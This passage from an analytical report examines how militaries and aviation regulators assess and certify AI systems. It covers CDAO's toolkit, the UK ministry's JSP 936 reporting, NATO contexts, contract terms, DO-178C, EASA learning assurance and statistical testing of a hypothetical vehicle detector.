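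In December 2024 CDAO added a version of the toolkit for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images or code. It keeps the structure and much of the content of the original, but adds or modifies questions and includes 33 more tools for the risks of such models. According to CDAO, it also includes a prescreening guide that helps users decide whether generative AI suits their purpose. This guide may be the part of the toolkit most likely to end a project. For example, staff who want a language model to add up fuel deliveries may realise, before anyone has spent money on the model, that a spreadsheet would do it better.

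### The toolkit in 2026

The toolkit remained available under another name after the Pentagon changed its policy. In August 2026 CDAO was offering it as the "AI Assurance (AIA) Toolkit", a "self-evaluation resource" for aligning projects with the department's AI ethical principles. The 2020 principles therefore still have an official tool, even though the January strategy does not mention them. In February the CDAO page offered help with "potential risks and ethical considerations", but by August it mentioned only potential risks. That deletion is weak evidence that project teams now work differently. The version for generative AI was still on CDAO's list of resources in June.

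CDAO still offers the toolkit, but presents it as help, and teams do not have to use it. The office reported directly to the deputy secretary of defense until 2025, when the department put the under secretary for research and engineering in charge of it. Some analysts warned that this could sideline its work. In Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026), Andrew Mapes, CDAO's acting principal deputy, argues that the change allows the office to move "much more quickly". Speed is also the main aim of the Department of War, which has set a 30-day target for deploying new commercial models. That gives a team time to answer a short list of questions, but little time to test a language model on every task that staff will give it.

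Autonomous weapons face a stricter procedure. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a report for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems. The directive requires rigorous verification and validation, realistic tests and consistency with the ethical principles. Several senior officials must approve a system before formal development and again before fielding, and they can reject it. A detector that only marks vehicles for analysts would probably not need their approval, although its mistakes could also contribute to a wrong strike.

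### The British senior officers

The UK Ministry of Defence published five ethical principles for AI in 2022. In November 2024 it added a directive on dependable AI, Joint Service Publication 936 (JSP 936), which covers all defence projects that include AI. In response, 17 organisations, including the Army and the Hydrographic Office, each nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The officers submit yearly statements on their organisations' compliance, supported by auditable evidence. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the statements and what the ministry learned from them.

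The ministry specifies that the senior officers "do not act as developers, testers, or certifiers", and that their job is to make sure their organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to escalate a problem. Project teams and technical experts assess individual systems, and the ministry wants them to manage risks at the lowest appropriate level. Novel, contentious or higher-risk applications may need approval from very senior people, including ministers, so a minister can stop a British project. The ministry does not report how many projects have gone to ministers, or whether ministers have refused any.

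The ministry defines assurance as gathering evidence and structuring it into a logical argument, which is roughly what engineers call an assurance case. For the vehicle detector, the argument might be that analysts can rely on it in daylight because it missed fewer than 1% of vehicles when tested on images from the right altitude. A critic can challenge each step, for instance by pointing out that all the images came from one summer. The ministry gives no example of such an argument and no error rate for any system, so the public can't tell how demanding the assessments are.

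According to the ministry, most of the changes were inside the organisations. Several updated their internal policies, over half introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, and some adapted a central assurance framework to their own work. The ministry reports that teams now develop AI with greater confidence and that suppliers understand its requirements better. It also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity, but this is a self-assessment, and the ministry provides no figures that would let others check it.

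The ministry is more open about the shortcomings. It calls its implementation of responsible AI "at a formative stage", and the biggest problem in all the statements was a shortage of suitably qualified and experienced people. Some technical experts have supported the senior officers alongside their main jobs, which worked for selected projects but won't be enough as the use of AI grows. The shortage matters more for testing than for most other tasks. An organisation without specialists can still write a policy and appoint an officer, but it may not notice that a supplier tested its detector on images from the training set.

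The statements also showed a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. Organisations with little experience risk duplicating each other's work and may be unable to recognise a poor product. The ministry admits that turning policy into guidance for specific uses "remains an ongoing task". NATO's principles leave the same gap, and a more detailed national directive had not closed it after almost a year.

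The ministry has since started testing models directly. In November 2025, Goussac and Boulanin report, its Defence AI Centre launched a pilot called the AI Model Arena with the British company Advai. It evaluates models against the ministry's own benchmarks for performance, reliability, robustness and security. Because a model can do badly on a benchmark, the results give a buyer more evidence than a statement that the right processes exist. But the buyer still has to decide what score is good enough and whether the benchmark resembles the conditions in which the unit will use the model.

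### A submarine, a camp and a whaling ship

Some studies apply principles to imagined projects in enough detail to show what a system would have to do. In *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), Anneken, Burkart and colleagues, who work for the sensor manufacturer Hensoldt and the Fraunhofer IOSB research institute, do this for three assistants that help soldiers interpret images. Drawing on several existing lists, including NATO's, they choose five principles (traceability, proportionality, governability, responsibility and reliability) and explain how each design meets them.

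In the first scenario, a network classifies ships seen through a submarine's periscope as military or civilian. The result for one of three vessels is uncertain, so a warning appears, and the officer clicks to open a heatmap (a saliency map) for each label. The military label came mainly from an object at the bow. The officer zooms in, recognises a whaling harpoon, concludes that the vessel is a fishing boat and orders the submarine to dive to avoid a collision. The software records the officer's clicks for later review.

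To show that this is feasible, Anneken and colleagues describe how existing methods could do it and demonstrate the classification on one photograph they selected, of a whaling ship. They propose a classifier trained on the 20 classes with the most pictures in the Jane's Fighting Ships database. For this photograph, it assigns 28% to "training ship", which they treat as rather civilian, and 20% to "patrol boat", which is military. They conclude that the result is too ambiguous for a clear decision.

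But the two highest scores add up to only 48%, and the other 52% is spread across the remaining 18 classes, so the top two alone do not show how likely the ship is to be military. If military classes account for 40 of those 52 points, the total is 60% military and 40% civilian, even though the top two scores favour civilian. An officer who has to choose between the two labels needs these totals.

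The warning appears only if the classifier is unsure. Whaling ships may be missing from its training data, as Anneken and colleagues suggest, and the classifier could just as easily have given "patrol boat" a score of 90%. The officer would then have received no warning, and the log would have shown a confident classification. Testers could check for this with 59 ships of types missing from the training data, as in the earlier test of the run-time monitor. They would also need to set a limit on unnecessary warnings about ships of types that are in the training data.

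It is also unclear whether the heatmap would help. The officer in the scenario identifies the harpoon by zooming in, and might have done so without the heatmap. Anneken and colleagues expect the assistant to shorten reaction times and its explanations to help users take responsibility for their decisions. However, they report no trial comparing officers with and without the heatmap. In the earlier experiments, explanations also made people more likely to accept wrong answers.

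The second scenario involves a camp with two security perimeters. An airborne sensor detects a fast vehicle to the south and a group of people to the east, but the system can't determine from the images whether the people are playing, running or digging. The officer points cameras at both, which show children playing and a truck carrying armed men. The system recommends that the local police escort the children away and proposes stronger measures against the truck, but the officer decides what to do.

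When the truck turns towards the camp, its picture blinks red until the officer clicks on it. The system logs the click, so an inspector can check traceability. The log would show that the officer clicked, but not that the officer had understood the warning. If it also recorded the time between the warning and the click, investigators could at least find cases where an officer clicked within half a second.

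Anneken and colleagues judged their own designs against their own principles and rejected none. Their study is useful mainly because it turns abstract principles into interface features that someone can build and test, such as a warning, a confirmation or an override. A system could fail inspection because it lacks the override, or fail testing because the override is too slow.

### Seventy-five military contexts

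A requirement that suits a submarine may not suit a military camp. *Context is Everything* (Meerveld and Lindelauf, 2025) starts from NATO's principles and sorts such settings using a framework from a longer article, *Operationalising Responsible AI in the Military Domain*, published in October 2025. The framework combines five domains (land, sea, air, space and cyberspace), five types of activity (offensive or defensive, each with or without physical force, plus support) and three phases of conflict (peace, the grey zone below open war, and high-intensity war), giving 75 contexts.

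Some of the comparisons come close to requirements. An underwater vehicle may have to avoid a mine in real time, so its operator needs an explanation immediately, with a confidence level. Decisions about avoiding a collision in orbit usually take hours or days, which leaves time for detailed audits before and after a manoeuvre. The same principle therefore leads to a time limit in one case and a set of documents in the other.

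Another example is a software agent that defends an electricity grid in the grey zone. It has to stop intruders without disrupting civilian services or crossing legal boundaries. Testers could make the protection of civilian services a testable requirement by simulating 299 independent intrusions and failing the agent if its response to any of them cuts off power to a civilian customer. Meerveld and Lindelauf do not propose such a test. Their cases are illustrations and do not assess an actual project.

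The framework would help set thresholds for the vehicle detector. In peacetime, when analysts use it to count trucks on an exercise, a false alarm wastes a few seconds. In high-intensity war, when its marks may feed into an attack, a false alarm could kill someone. Even if the network is identical, it should have to meet different limits. The 75 contexts do not distinguish snow from sand, though, and that difference may affect the miss rate more than the phase of the conflict does. A project would therefore have to combine the framework with a list of operating conditions. Meerveld and Lindelauf also acknowledge that many missions fall between categories, and they suggest combining the relevant contexts.

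The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), the white paper with the catalogue of metrics discussed earlier, is also some way from practice. It describes itself as "food for thought". Ten of its 16 listed authors work for companies, including Airbus, Thales and MBDA, and three work for defence ministries. It proposes an acquisition process in which risk assessment includes the risk that remains after countermeasures, and it illustrates the effects of AI with fictional scenarios. It recommends a European repository of AI risks in defence, more monitoring of systems in use, and dedicated testing infrastructure. A repository of real failures could be especially useful to buyers, who could check, for example, whether a detector like the one on offer had failed in fog, if companies and ministries were willing to report such failures.

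### An investor that uses NATO's principles

The NATO Innovation Fund invests in start-ups whose technology has both civilian and military uses, and it can turn a company down. Its *NIF Responsible Investment Strategy* (2026) sets out five criteria for responsible use: strategic alignment, the importance of the capability, leadership and governance, risks, and NATO's principles. The fund assesses the company and its business strategy as well as the technology, and consults outside experts from government, industry, universities, the military and international law.

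Strategic alignment includes financial success, so the same framework covers both responsible use and the business case. The fund does not publish how it weighs the five criteria, so a company with good sales prospects and only vague plans for shutting down its system might still do well overall. Early evidence is also bound to be thin, because a young company may have no finished product to test. Asking about its leaders' attitude to safety is reasonable at that stage, but the answers are weak evidence of how the product will behave.

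The fund's firmest rules are pass-or-fail exclusions. It does not invest in companies whose primary activity is making or trading weapons that international law prohibits, or in fracking or Arctic drilling. The strategy contains no comparable rule for AI, such as refusing to invest in a company that can't show where its training data came from.

After investing, the fund reviews responsible use every year and works with each company on an action plan. The strategy does not specify what happens if a company ignores its plan, but an investor can usually apply pressure by withholding further money. In June 2026 the strategy described NATO as still "building relevant frameworks" for several technologies, including AI. The fund built its own framework, although it would be an obvious user of a finished certification standard.

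### Requirements in a contract

Armed forces buy most of their AI from companies, so a contract may be the most effective place for a requirement. Goussac and Boulanin divide procurement into six phases, from assessing what the military needs to reviewing the result. They consider specifying requirements and the contract especially important for responsible AI. Before inviting bids, the buyer has to write requirements that are "explicit, testable and contractable". The contract then determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for which failures.

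"Contractable" adds something to the idea of a testable requirement, because the two sides must also agree on what follows from a failure. For the vehicle detector, besides the fixed versions and notice of changes mentioned earlier, the terms might be (the periods are illustrative):

- Specification: The invitation to bid states the limits on missed vehicles and false alarms and the conditions in which they apply.
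- Proof: The supplier hands over its own test results, but acceptance depends on a test by people the buyer has chosen, using images the supplier has never seen.
- Updates: No new version goes to a unit until it has passed the same test.
- Records: The supplier keeps the training records for ten years, open to an inspector with clearance.
- Failure: If the detector fails, the supplier has 90 days to correct it. After that, the buyer may cancel the contract and recover its payments.

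The last term gives the supplier a reason to take the others seriously. The second term reflects a warning from Goussac and Boulanin that demanding assurances from a supplier does not verify them. They recommend that procurement authorities build up their own expertise or use trusted outside evaluators. Britain has a shortage of specialists, so many authorities will probably need outside help, at least for a while.

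The United States planned terms of this kind in its 2022 strategy for implementing responsible AI, which called for standard contract language on independent testing, performance monitoring, and what happens when the military can't use a system in accordance with its principles. Goussac and Boulanin consider it unclear how such guidance works when the Pentagon buys AI quickly, as in the Replicator programme, which aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months.

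A term in recent American agreements is less useful for testing. The Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'* reports that eight companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, agreed to let the Pentagon use their technology in classified settings for "lawful operational use". The phrase corresponds to NATO's principle of lawfulness and describes what the customer may do, but it sets no standard for how well the model must work. A model that invents half of an intelligence summary could still comply with it. The agreements may contain other terms that the Pentagon has not published.

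Fast procurement creates another difficulty. Under its 2024 procurement model, Britain wants to deliver digital projects within three years, starting with a minimum version that it improves later. This can work well for reliability, since a detector approved only for clear daylight can be approved for dusk once it passes a test in those conditions. It works badly for traceability, because if the first version leaves out records of who labelled the training images, nobody may be able to reconstruct them two years later. Goussac and Boulanin warn that buyers may find it hard to add such measures afterwards, so the first version should include these records.

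Ukraine has gone furthest in letting units choose their own products. They can buy more than 1,000 directly through its Brave1 marketplace. Products reportedly have to pass a legal and ethical review first, covering Ukrainian law, humanitarian law and NATO-compatible standards. A product can presumably fail this review, but little is known about how the reviewers work or what they have rejected. Units at the front quickly find out whether a drone works, which may weed out unreliable products faster than most reviews. However, front-line use is a poor way to discover mistakes about civilians, because the unit may never learn of them.

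Goussac and Boulanin recommend that states publish what they expect from suppliers, including acceptable error rates, confidence thresholds, documentation and test methods. They drew on documents, interviews and a closed workshop, and found it difficult to establish how states apply their principles when speeding up procurement. Suppliers probably have the same difficulty finding out what a buyer will accept.

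### Do assessed systems behave better?

Reports from organisations that apply their own principles are good evidence that a procedure is feasible. Britain got 17 organisations to appoint senior officers and report on their progress within about a year, and the exercise exposed gaps in skills and contracts. But neither CDAO's descriptions of its toolkit nor the British report gives the number of working hours an assessment takes, which a project lead would want to know before agreeing to one.

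These case reports can't show that an assessed detector misses fewer vehicles than an unassessed one. Even if a toolkit's users had better detectors, the toolkit might not be the reason, because teams that volunteer for an assessment are probably more careful to begin with and may also have more money and better data. Senior officers who report on their own organisations also have reason to emphasise progress.

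In a fair comparison, researchers would randomly choose which projects receive an assessment, and independent testers would measure all the resulting systems in the same way. Suppose 40% of detectors fail the independent test without an assessment and 20% fail with one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 80 projects in each group. Few Allies are likely to have 160 comparable projects, but several could pool their results. Comparing miss rates instead of passes and failures could reduce the number needed.

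A cheaper alternative is to test each detector before and after its assessment. Some of the improvement would have other causes, since developers would improve their detectors even without an assessment. But if the miss rate in snow fell only in projects whose teams had written a statement of concern about snow, the statement would be a plausible explanation.

Until someone runs such a study, defence ministries could publish how many projects they assessed and how many they changed, delayed or refused as a result. These totals need not reveal anything about a particular system. If a ministry had assessed 200 projects and refused none, its teams might be abandoning bad ideas early, or its assessors might be approving everything. The number of changes and delays would help outsiders tell which was happening.

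## Whether certifying the process can verify the learned component

NATO's certification standard was to be a process standard, and the case reports do not show whether projects that follow a good process end up with better detectors. A NATO certificate would therefore rest on the inference that a detector built by a good process will behave properly. For conventional software, engineers can support this inference by tracing each requirement into the code. They cannot do this with a trained network, and civil aviation has spent years looking for another method.

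### The case for certifying the process

Many defects in learned components come from carelessness. A developer leaves test images in the training data, two people label half-hidden trucks by different rules, or nobody notices that all the snow pictures come from one afternoon. Testing may not reveal these defects, and test images in the training data inflate the test result. A process standard can prevent such defects by requiring someone to check for them. EASA (2026), the European Union's aviation safety agency, argues in a paper for Asian and Pacific authorities that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process used to develop it".

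Good practice also makes a test more informative. By Bayes' rule,

odds that a certified detector is good = odds before the test × (chance that a good detector passes ÷ chance that a bad one passes)

In the 299-vehicle test, a good detector, with a miss rate of 0.1%, passes 74% of the time, and a bad one, with a miss rate of 1%, passes about 5% of the time. A pass therefore multiplies the odds that a detector is good by about 15. If only five of 100 submitted detectors are good, as in the earlier example, fewer than half of the certificates go to good ones. If a process standard raised that number to 50, about 94% of certificates would go to good detectors, compared with half if there were no test. This benefit depends on whether the standard improves what suppliers submit, which nobody seems to have measured for military AI.

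Process certification also suits an alliance. Allies may never agree on a miss rate, but they could agree that every project records where its data came from, has outsiders run the tests and names the officer who accepted the risk. A Dutch officer who borrows a Polish detector would then know which steps the Polish project had followed. Auditors can check most of this without taking the model out of the country. They can read the labelling instructions and interview staff, then tell other Allies only whether the project complied. A process audit also remains useful when the developer retrains the network, whereas test results apply only to the version tested.

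### What DO-178C shows about conventional software

The best precedent is DO-178C, the standard for software in civil aircraft, which the American body RTCA published in 2011. It sorts software into five levels by the worst harm a failure could cause, from A (catastrophic) to E (no effect on safety). Level A has 71 objectives and level D has 26. The objectives cover how a team plans, reviews, tests and documents its work, and none sets a failure rate.

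The team breaks each requirement into more detailed ones, implements those in code, and records the links in both directions. *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation*, in Military & Aerospace Electronics, explains that developers have to connect the software's behaviour to documented requirements and show by testing that it satisfies each one.

Suppose a program must warn the pilot if the aircraft is below 150 metres and the landing gear is up. At level A, the tests must show that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Three tests are enough: low with the gear up (warning), high with the gear up (no warning), and low with the gear down (no warning). At level C, the tests only have to run every line of code. If a line never runs in tests based on the requirements, the team has to find out whether a test or a requirement is missing, or whether the line shouldn't be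 there. An assessor who reads the records of these checks therefore learns something about the program's behaviour, including whether it contains functions that nobody asked for.

The method is not perfect even for conventional software. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor. The software largely did what its designers had specified, but the specification was wrong. Accidents caused by aircraft software that does not meet its requirements are very rare. This counts in favour of DO-178C, though pilots, backup systems and years of operating experience also contribute to that record.

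### Why the link is missing in a trained network

The slide presentation *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), from a joint committee of the aerospace standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts conventional software with machine learning. People design conventional software for other people to read, and its source code can be traced to functional requirements. In machine learning, a machine produces the detailed design, which is "not directly traceable to functional needs". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for two helicopter manufacturers and an avionics company, describes machine-learned functions as "inferred from data rather than hard-coded from requirements".

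Processing a single photograph typically runs all of the detector's code, so under the coverage rule the team could report 100% coverage after testing one picture. A detector with random parameters would get the same score. Engineers could use DO-178C to verify that the program multiplies each pixel by the right stored number, but this would not show whether the detector can find trucks with those numbers.

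Researchers have looked for a better measure, such as the share of a network's units that become active during testing. In 2020 Fabrice Harel-Canada and colleagues found that tests designed to raise this share detected fewer defects, and they doubted that raising it was a meaningful goal.

Unintended functions are also harder to find in a neural network. If a programmer had written a rule that marks sheds with long shadows as trucks, a reviewer could see that no requirement called for it. In a network, the same behavior is spread over thousands of parameters that also help to find real trucks. A reviewer can't pick out the ones that shouldn't be there, so testers have to think of testing the network on sheds with long shadows.

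### Learning assurance

EASA's proposed replacement is learning assurance. In a March 2024 concept paper, EASA defines it as planned and systematic actions to show, with adequate confidence, that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process. The resulting component must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise (work on data it was not trained on) and be robust enough. The definition therefore covers both how the developer worked and how well the model performs. A detector with perfect development records would not satisfy it if the miss rate were 5% and the specified limit were 1%.

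Engineers often draw conventional development as a V, in which requirements run down one side to the code and tests run up the other, with each test checking the level opposite it. EASA credits a 2020 joint project with turning the V into a W for machine learning, adding steps to prepare the data, train the model and verify what it has learned. The developer then converts the model to run on the aircraft's hardware and verifies it again, in case the conversion has changed its outputs.

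EASA does not yet consider this sufficient for the most dangerous functions. For some of the hardest objectives, there is no agreed way to show compliance at the highest levels of criticality. In aircraft, EASA will therefore initially accept components trained on labelled data only at level C or below, and those trained without labels only at level D or below. It also rules out lowering a learned component's level, which engineers can otherwise sometimes do when an independent part provides a backup. Because EASA expects that developers will not always be able to "open the AI black box", it has separate objectives for reducing the remaining risk.

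This guidance already affects some manufacturers. After applicants proposed building neural networks into their systems, EASA issued a special condition, *Trustworthiness of Machine Learning based Systems* (2022), which requires applicants to demonstrate compliance with each applicable objective in an earlier version of the concept paper. The special condition still lists DO-178C as advisory material, presumably for the ordinary software around the network. EASA can refuse to certify an aircraft, but NATO has not said publicly that its review board has any comparable power.

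EASA is still preparing general rules. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. A second proposal, due in 2026, would apply them to particular parts of aviation, according to Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation*. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the agency was moving toward this second step. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report in the US government's transport library, still describes uncertainty about how to use and confidently certify such systems.

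### The joint standard of SAE and EUROCAE

The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to write a standard for developing aircraft and air traffic systems that contain machine learning. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. A first ballot produced about 1,800 comments. In August 2025 the committee aimed to publish in June 2026, but in late October 2026 EUROCAE's *WG-114* still listed ED-324 as a draft, with a target of 31 December 2026. The supporting information and worked examples are due in June 2027.

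According to SAE International and EUROCAE, the first issue of the standard will cover only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before deployment, up to level C. Engineers first have to assess the hazards, and they can't use the standard if the assessment gives a level above C. Information security and human factors are out of scope, although EUROCAE is drafting separate reports on both. The vehicle detector would fit the technical scope, since its developers train it on labelled images and then freeze it. But the standard would help little with governability, which depends on operators, or with an enemy who tampers with the images.

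The committee describes its method as an objectives-based process, but it also writes that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". On the same slide, it describes a deployed model as either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. These statements are consistent only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold. A detector that misses 0.9% of vehicles would then be correct under a 1% limit. Few programmers would use the word that way, and a certificate should state the error rate so that a commander doesn't read "correct" as "free of errors".

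The document's working title has also changed, from "Process Standard for Development and Certification Approval" in EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) to the current, more modest "Development and Assurance considerations". The change may be only editorial.

In May 2025 a European Defence Agency working group included ARP6983/ED-324 in a list of 56 standards relevant to trustworthy military AI, about half of which were unfinished. NATO is late with its standard, but so is the aviation industry, which has decades of experience certifying software and a regulator that can enforce the finished standard.

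### An assurance case for the vehicle detector

Another way to connect process and behaviour is to write down the whole argument and show what supports each step. The University of York's AMLAS guidance, the source of the earlier pedestrian example, does this for learned components in six stages: defining the scope, setting safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and a template for the part of the argument that the evidence supports. Under AMLAS, developers should justify, for example, that the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced, and the verification data should be data they have not seen.

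A short case for the vehicle detector might start from the claim that analysts can rely on version 7 to find vehicles in clear daylight, without snow, from 500 to 1,000 metres. The results in the table are invented.

| Supporting claim | Evidence | Rests on |
|---|---|---|
| A limit of 1% missed vehicles is strict enough for the patrol | Hazard analysis, signed by the officer who accepts the risk | Judgement |
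| The detector misses fewer than 1% of vehicles | One miss among 473 vehicles, each from a separate flight | Measurement |
| It gives no more than one false alarm per 20 images | 60 false alarms in 2,000 images | Measurement |
| The test flights resemble the unit's own flights | Testers drew places and times at random from the unit's flight plans | Process |
| The testers know where every vehicle stood | Ground crews recorded positions during each flight | Process |
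| The developer never saw the test images | Access log kept by the testers | Process |
| Every drone carries the tested version | Matching hashes | Measurement |
| The unit uses the detector only in the approved conditions | Standing orders, and an altitude alarm that worked in 59 of 59 trials | Process and measurement |
| Operators stop using its marks within 30 seconds of a fault | 58 successes in 60 unannounced trials | Measurement |

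Process evidence shows whether the measurements are valid and relevant, but it can't replace them. Without the measured claims, the case would describe a well-documented detector with an unknown miss rate. The case also needs the process claims, because otherwise the measured miss rate might apply only to the places the testers happened to visit, or to images the developer had already used for training.

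Suppose an assessor in this case sees a 5% chance that the true miss rate is too high, a 10% chance that the test flights were unlike the unit's own and a 5% chance that the developer saw the images. In the worst case these probabilities add up, leaving 80% confidence in the detector. Running more tests would reduce only the first, so the assessor might do better to spend the money on test flights more like the unit's own.

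An assurance case can also become mere paperwork. In 2006 a British Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, an assurance case about safety. In *The Nimrod Review* (2009), Charles Haddon-Cave found that the safety case had missed the danger, partly because everyone involved assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service was safe anyway. Stating the evidence for a claim makes the claim easier to challenge, but somebody still has to look for reasons to reject it.

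### Checklists and false confidence

Critics argue that process certificates not only leave behaviour unmeasured but can also make people less careful. Suppose a detector misses 5% of vehicles, and analysts find 80% of the missed ones in any image they check by eye. Before certification, they check every image, and 1% of vehicles go unnoticed. After certification, they trust the detector and check only a fifth of the images, so 4.2% go unnoticed, about four times as many, although the detector hasn't changed.

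Responsible Ai UK's *Frameworks and Toolkits for Assuring Responsible AI* (2025) finds that many toolkits create a "false sense of security" through checkbox compliance, rely heavily on documentation, and lack meaningful metrics beyond self-assessment. The OECD's catalogue contained 939 tools for trustworthy AI in July 2025, but there is little evidence that any of them are widely used. The white paper warns that having so many toolkits could encourage organisations to claim to be responsible without changing anything important.

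The paper is mainly informed opinion. Responsible AI UK, a publicly funded research programme, based it largely on an online workshop in April 2025 with researchers, companies and officials. It is better support for the view that the toolkits are unproven than for the view that they cause harm. Some participants had good experiences. Project managers at the software company Kainos used a set of cards with questions about responsible innovation and found that these helped their teams think about what to do and why. Such questions may well prevent mistakes, but a commander shouldn't treat the answers as test results.

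### Clauses that a detector can fail

Supporters of process standards can reply that nothing prevents such a standard from requiring measurements. The objection applies to weak clauses, and the same subject can produce very different ones:

| Clause | What can fail it | What a commander learns |
|---|---|---|
| The project has a procedure for testing in snow | A project without the document | Somebody thought about snow |
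| The project tests in snow and records the result | A project that skipped the test | The miss rate in snow, if the commander sees the record |
| An officer outside the project sets a limit in advance, and independent testers confirm that the detector meets it | The detector | The miss rate is below that officer's limit |
| The same, but the limit may not exceed 1% if soldiers rely on the marks | The detector, or a project with a lax limit | The miss rate is below 1% |

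The third clause could still belong to a process standard, because it can be applied to an intrusion detector or a climate model by changing the measure and limit. The variety of NATO's projects is therefore no reason to leave out measured results. The last clause needs separate numbers for each type of use, so it belongs in a product standard. NATO could begin by applying the third clause to every use, then add fixed limits for the few uses in which a mistake can kill someone.

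A process standard can also guide developers in looking for failures. At the workshop, Germany's Fraunhofer Institute described a method that divides a network's inputs by meaningful features and searches systematically for combinations in which the network does badly. For the vehicle detector, these features could be time of day, altitude, ground and type of vehicle. If a clause required this search, it might reveal that the detector misses fuel trucks on wet roads at dusk, a combination nobody had thought to test. The testers should then confirm the weakness on new images, because a few of the hundreds of combinations searched will look bad by chance.

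The reply works only if the measured clauses are compulsory and failing them has consequences. If a project can offset a failed snow test with good marks for documentation, the standard has the problem its critics describe.

### Updates after certification

When a team changes certified aircraft software, it works out which requirements and lines of code the change affects, then reviews and retests those. After retraining a network, the team can't safely assume any part of it is unaffected. EASA warns in its 2026 paper that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates. Draft ED-324 avoids part of the problem by excluding models that continue to learn in use, but every retrained version still needs new evidence.

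An assurance case can limit the extra work, because it shows which claims a change affects:

- A new cut-off score leaves the network unchanged. If the testers stored its scores for every candidate object, they can recount the misses and false alarms without new flights, as long as the unit chose the cut-off before seeing the recount.
- A new display affects the trials with operators but not the miss rate.
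- Retraining invalidates the miss rate, the false-alarm rate and probably the operator trials, since operators know the old version's weaknesses. The hazard analysis and the rules about who may see the test images can stay.
- A move to northern Norway in January undermines the claim that the test flights resemble the unit's own, although nobody has changed the model.

A certificate needs an expiry date and a list of events that end it early, including some unrelated to the software.

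A certifier can approve a process for changing a system in advance and still require each new version to be tested. The US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI-enabled medical devices submit a plan for future changes that describes how each change will be validated and assesses its risks. Once the agency has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. For the vehicle detector, such a plan might allow retraining on more pictures from the same camera if each version passes the full test, but require a new certificate for a different camera.

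The certifier should also count failed attempts. A supplier who submits 12 retrained versions in a year, each with a miss rate of exactly 1%, has a 46% chance of passing the 299-vehicle test at least once by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% would require about 545 vehicles per test.

### Models without a fixed use

General-purpose models fit poorly with NATO's demand for "explicit, well-defined use cases", and this also affects process certification. A large language model is developed without any requirement about intelligence summaries that an auditor could check, and NATO has little influence over its development. Aviation offers no ready example either. The first issue of ED-324 will not cover these systems, and EASA plans to extend its framework to generative AI later. EASA (2026) released a new draft of its concept paper in June, but the notice lists reinforcement learning and symbolic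 AI among the additions, not language models.

NATO could instead certify each application, meaning the model together with its instructions, the documents it receives, the people who read its output and the decisions they may base on it. "Summarise one intelligence report in English for an analyst who also has the original" is a well-defined use. Testers could give the system 299 reports and fail it if any summary contradicts its report on a point of substance. A pass would show, with 95% confidence, that this version of the model makes such errors in fewer than 1% of summaries of similar reports.

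Testing time grows quickly with the number of uses. If staff had 40 uses and a person needed 20 minutes to check each output, testing all of them once would take one person almost 4,000 hours, or more than two years of work.

In its 2026 paper, EASA proposes that a software tool may not need qualification if people fully and independently verify its output, but that a tool used without such checks needs qualification in proportion to the risk. Under this rule, a language model that drafts a letter for an officer to correct would need little testing, while one whose summaries go straight to a commander would need a lot. The exemption should require evidence that people actually check the output, since they often accept wrong advice from a system that is usually right.

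Defining the uses is not enough if staff can create a new one by typing a sentence. An application with a fixed task and a field for uploading a report is easier to keep within its approved use than an open chat window. Testers could try several hundred requests outside the approved uses and count how many the application carries out.

This gives up much of what makes these models attractive, and some staff will reasonably want the open chat window. NATO could then treat "the requests that headquarters staff make" as the use case. Each month, testers would check the answers to a random sample of requests from the logs and report the error rate. That would be a real measurement, but the average would hide weak tasks. It would also go out of date as soon as staff began asking for something new, which could happen within a day in a crisis.
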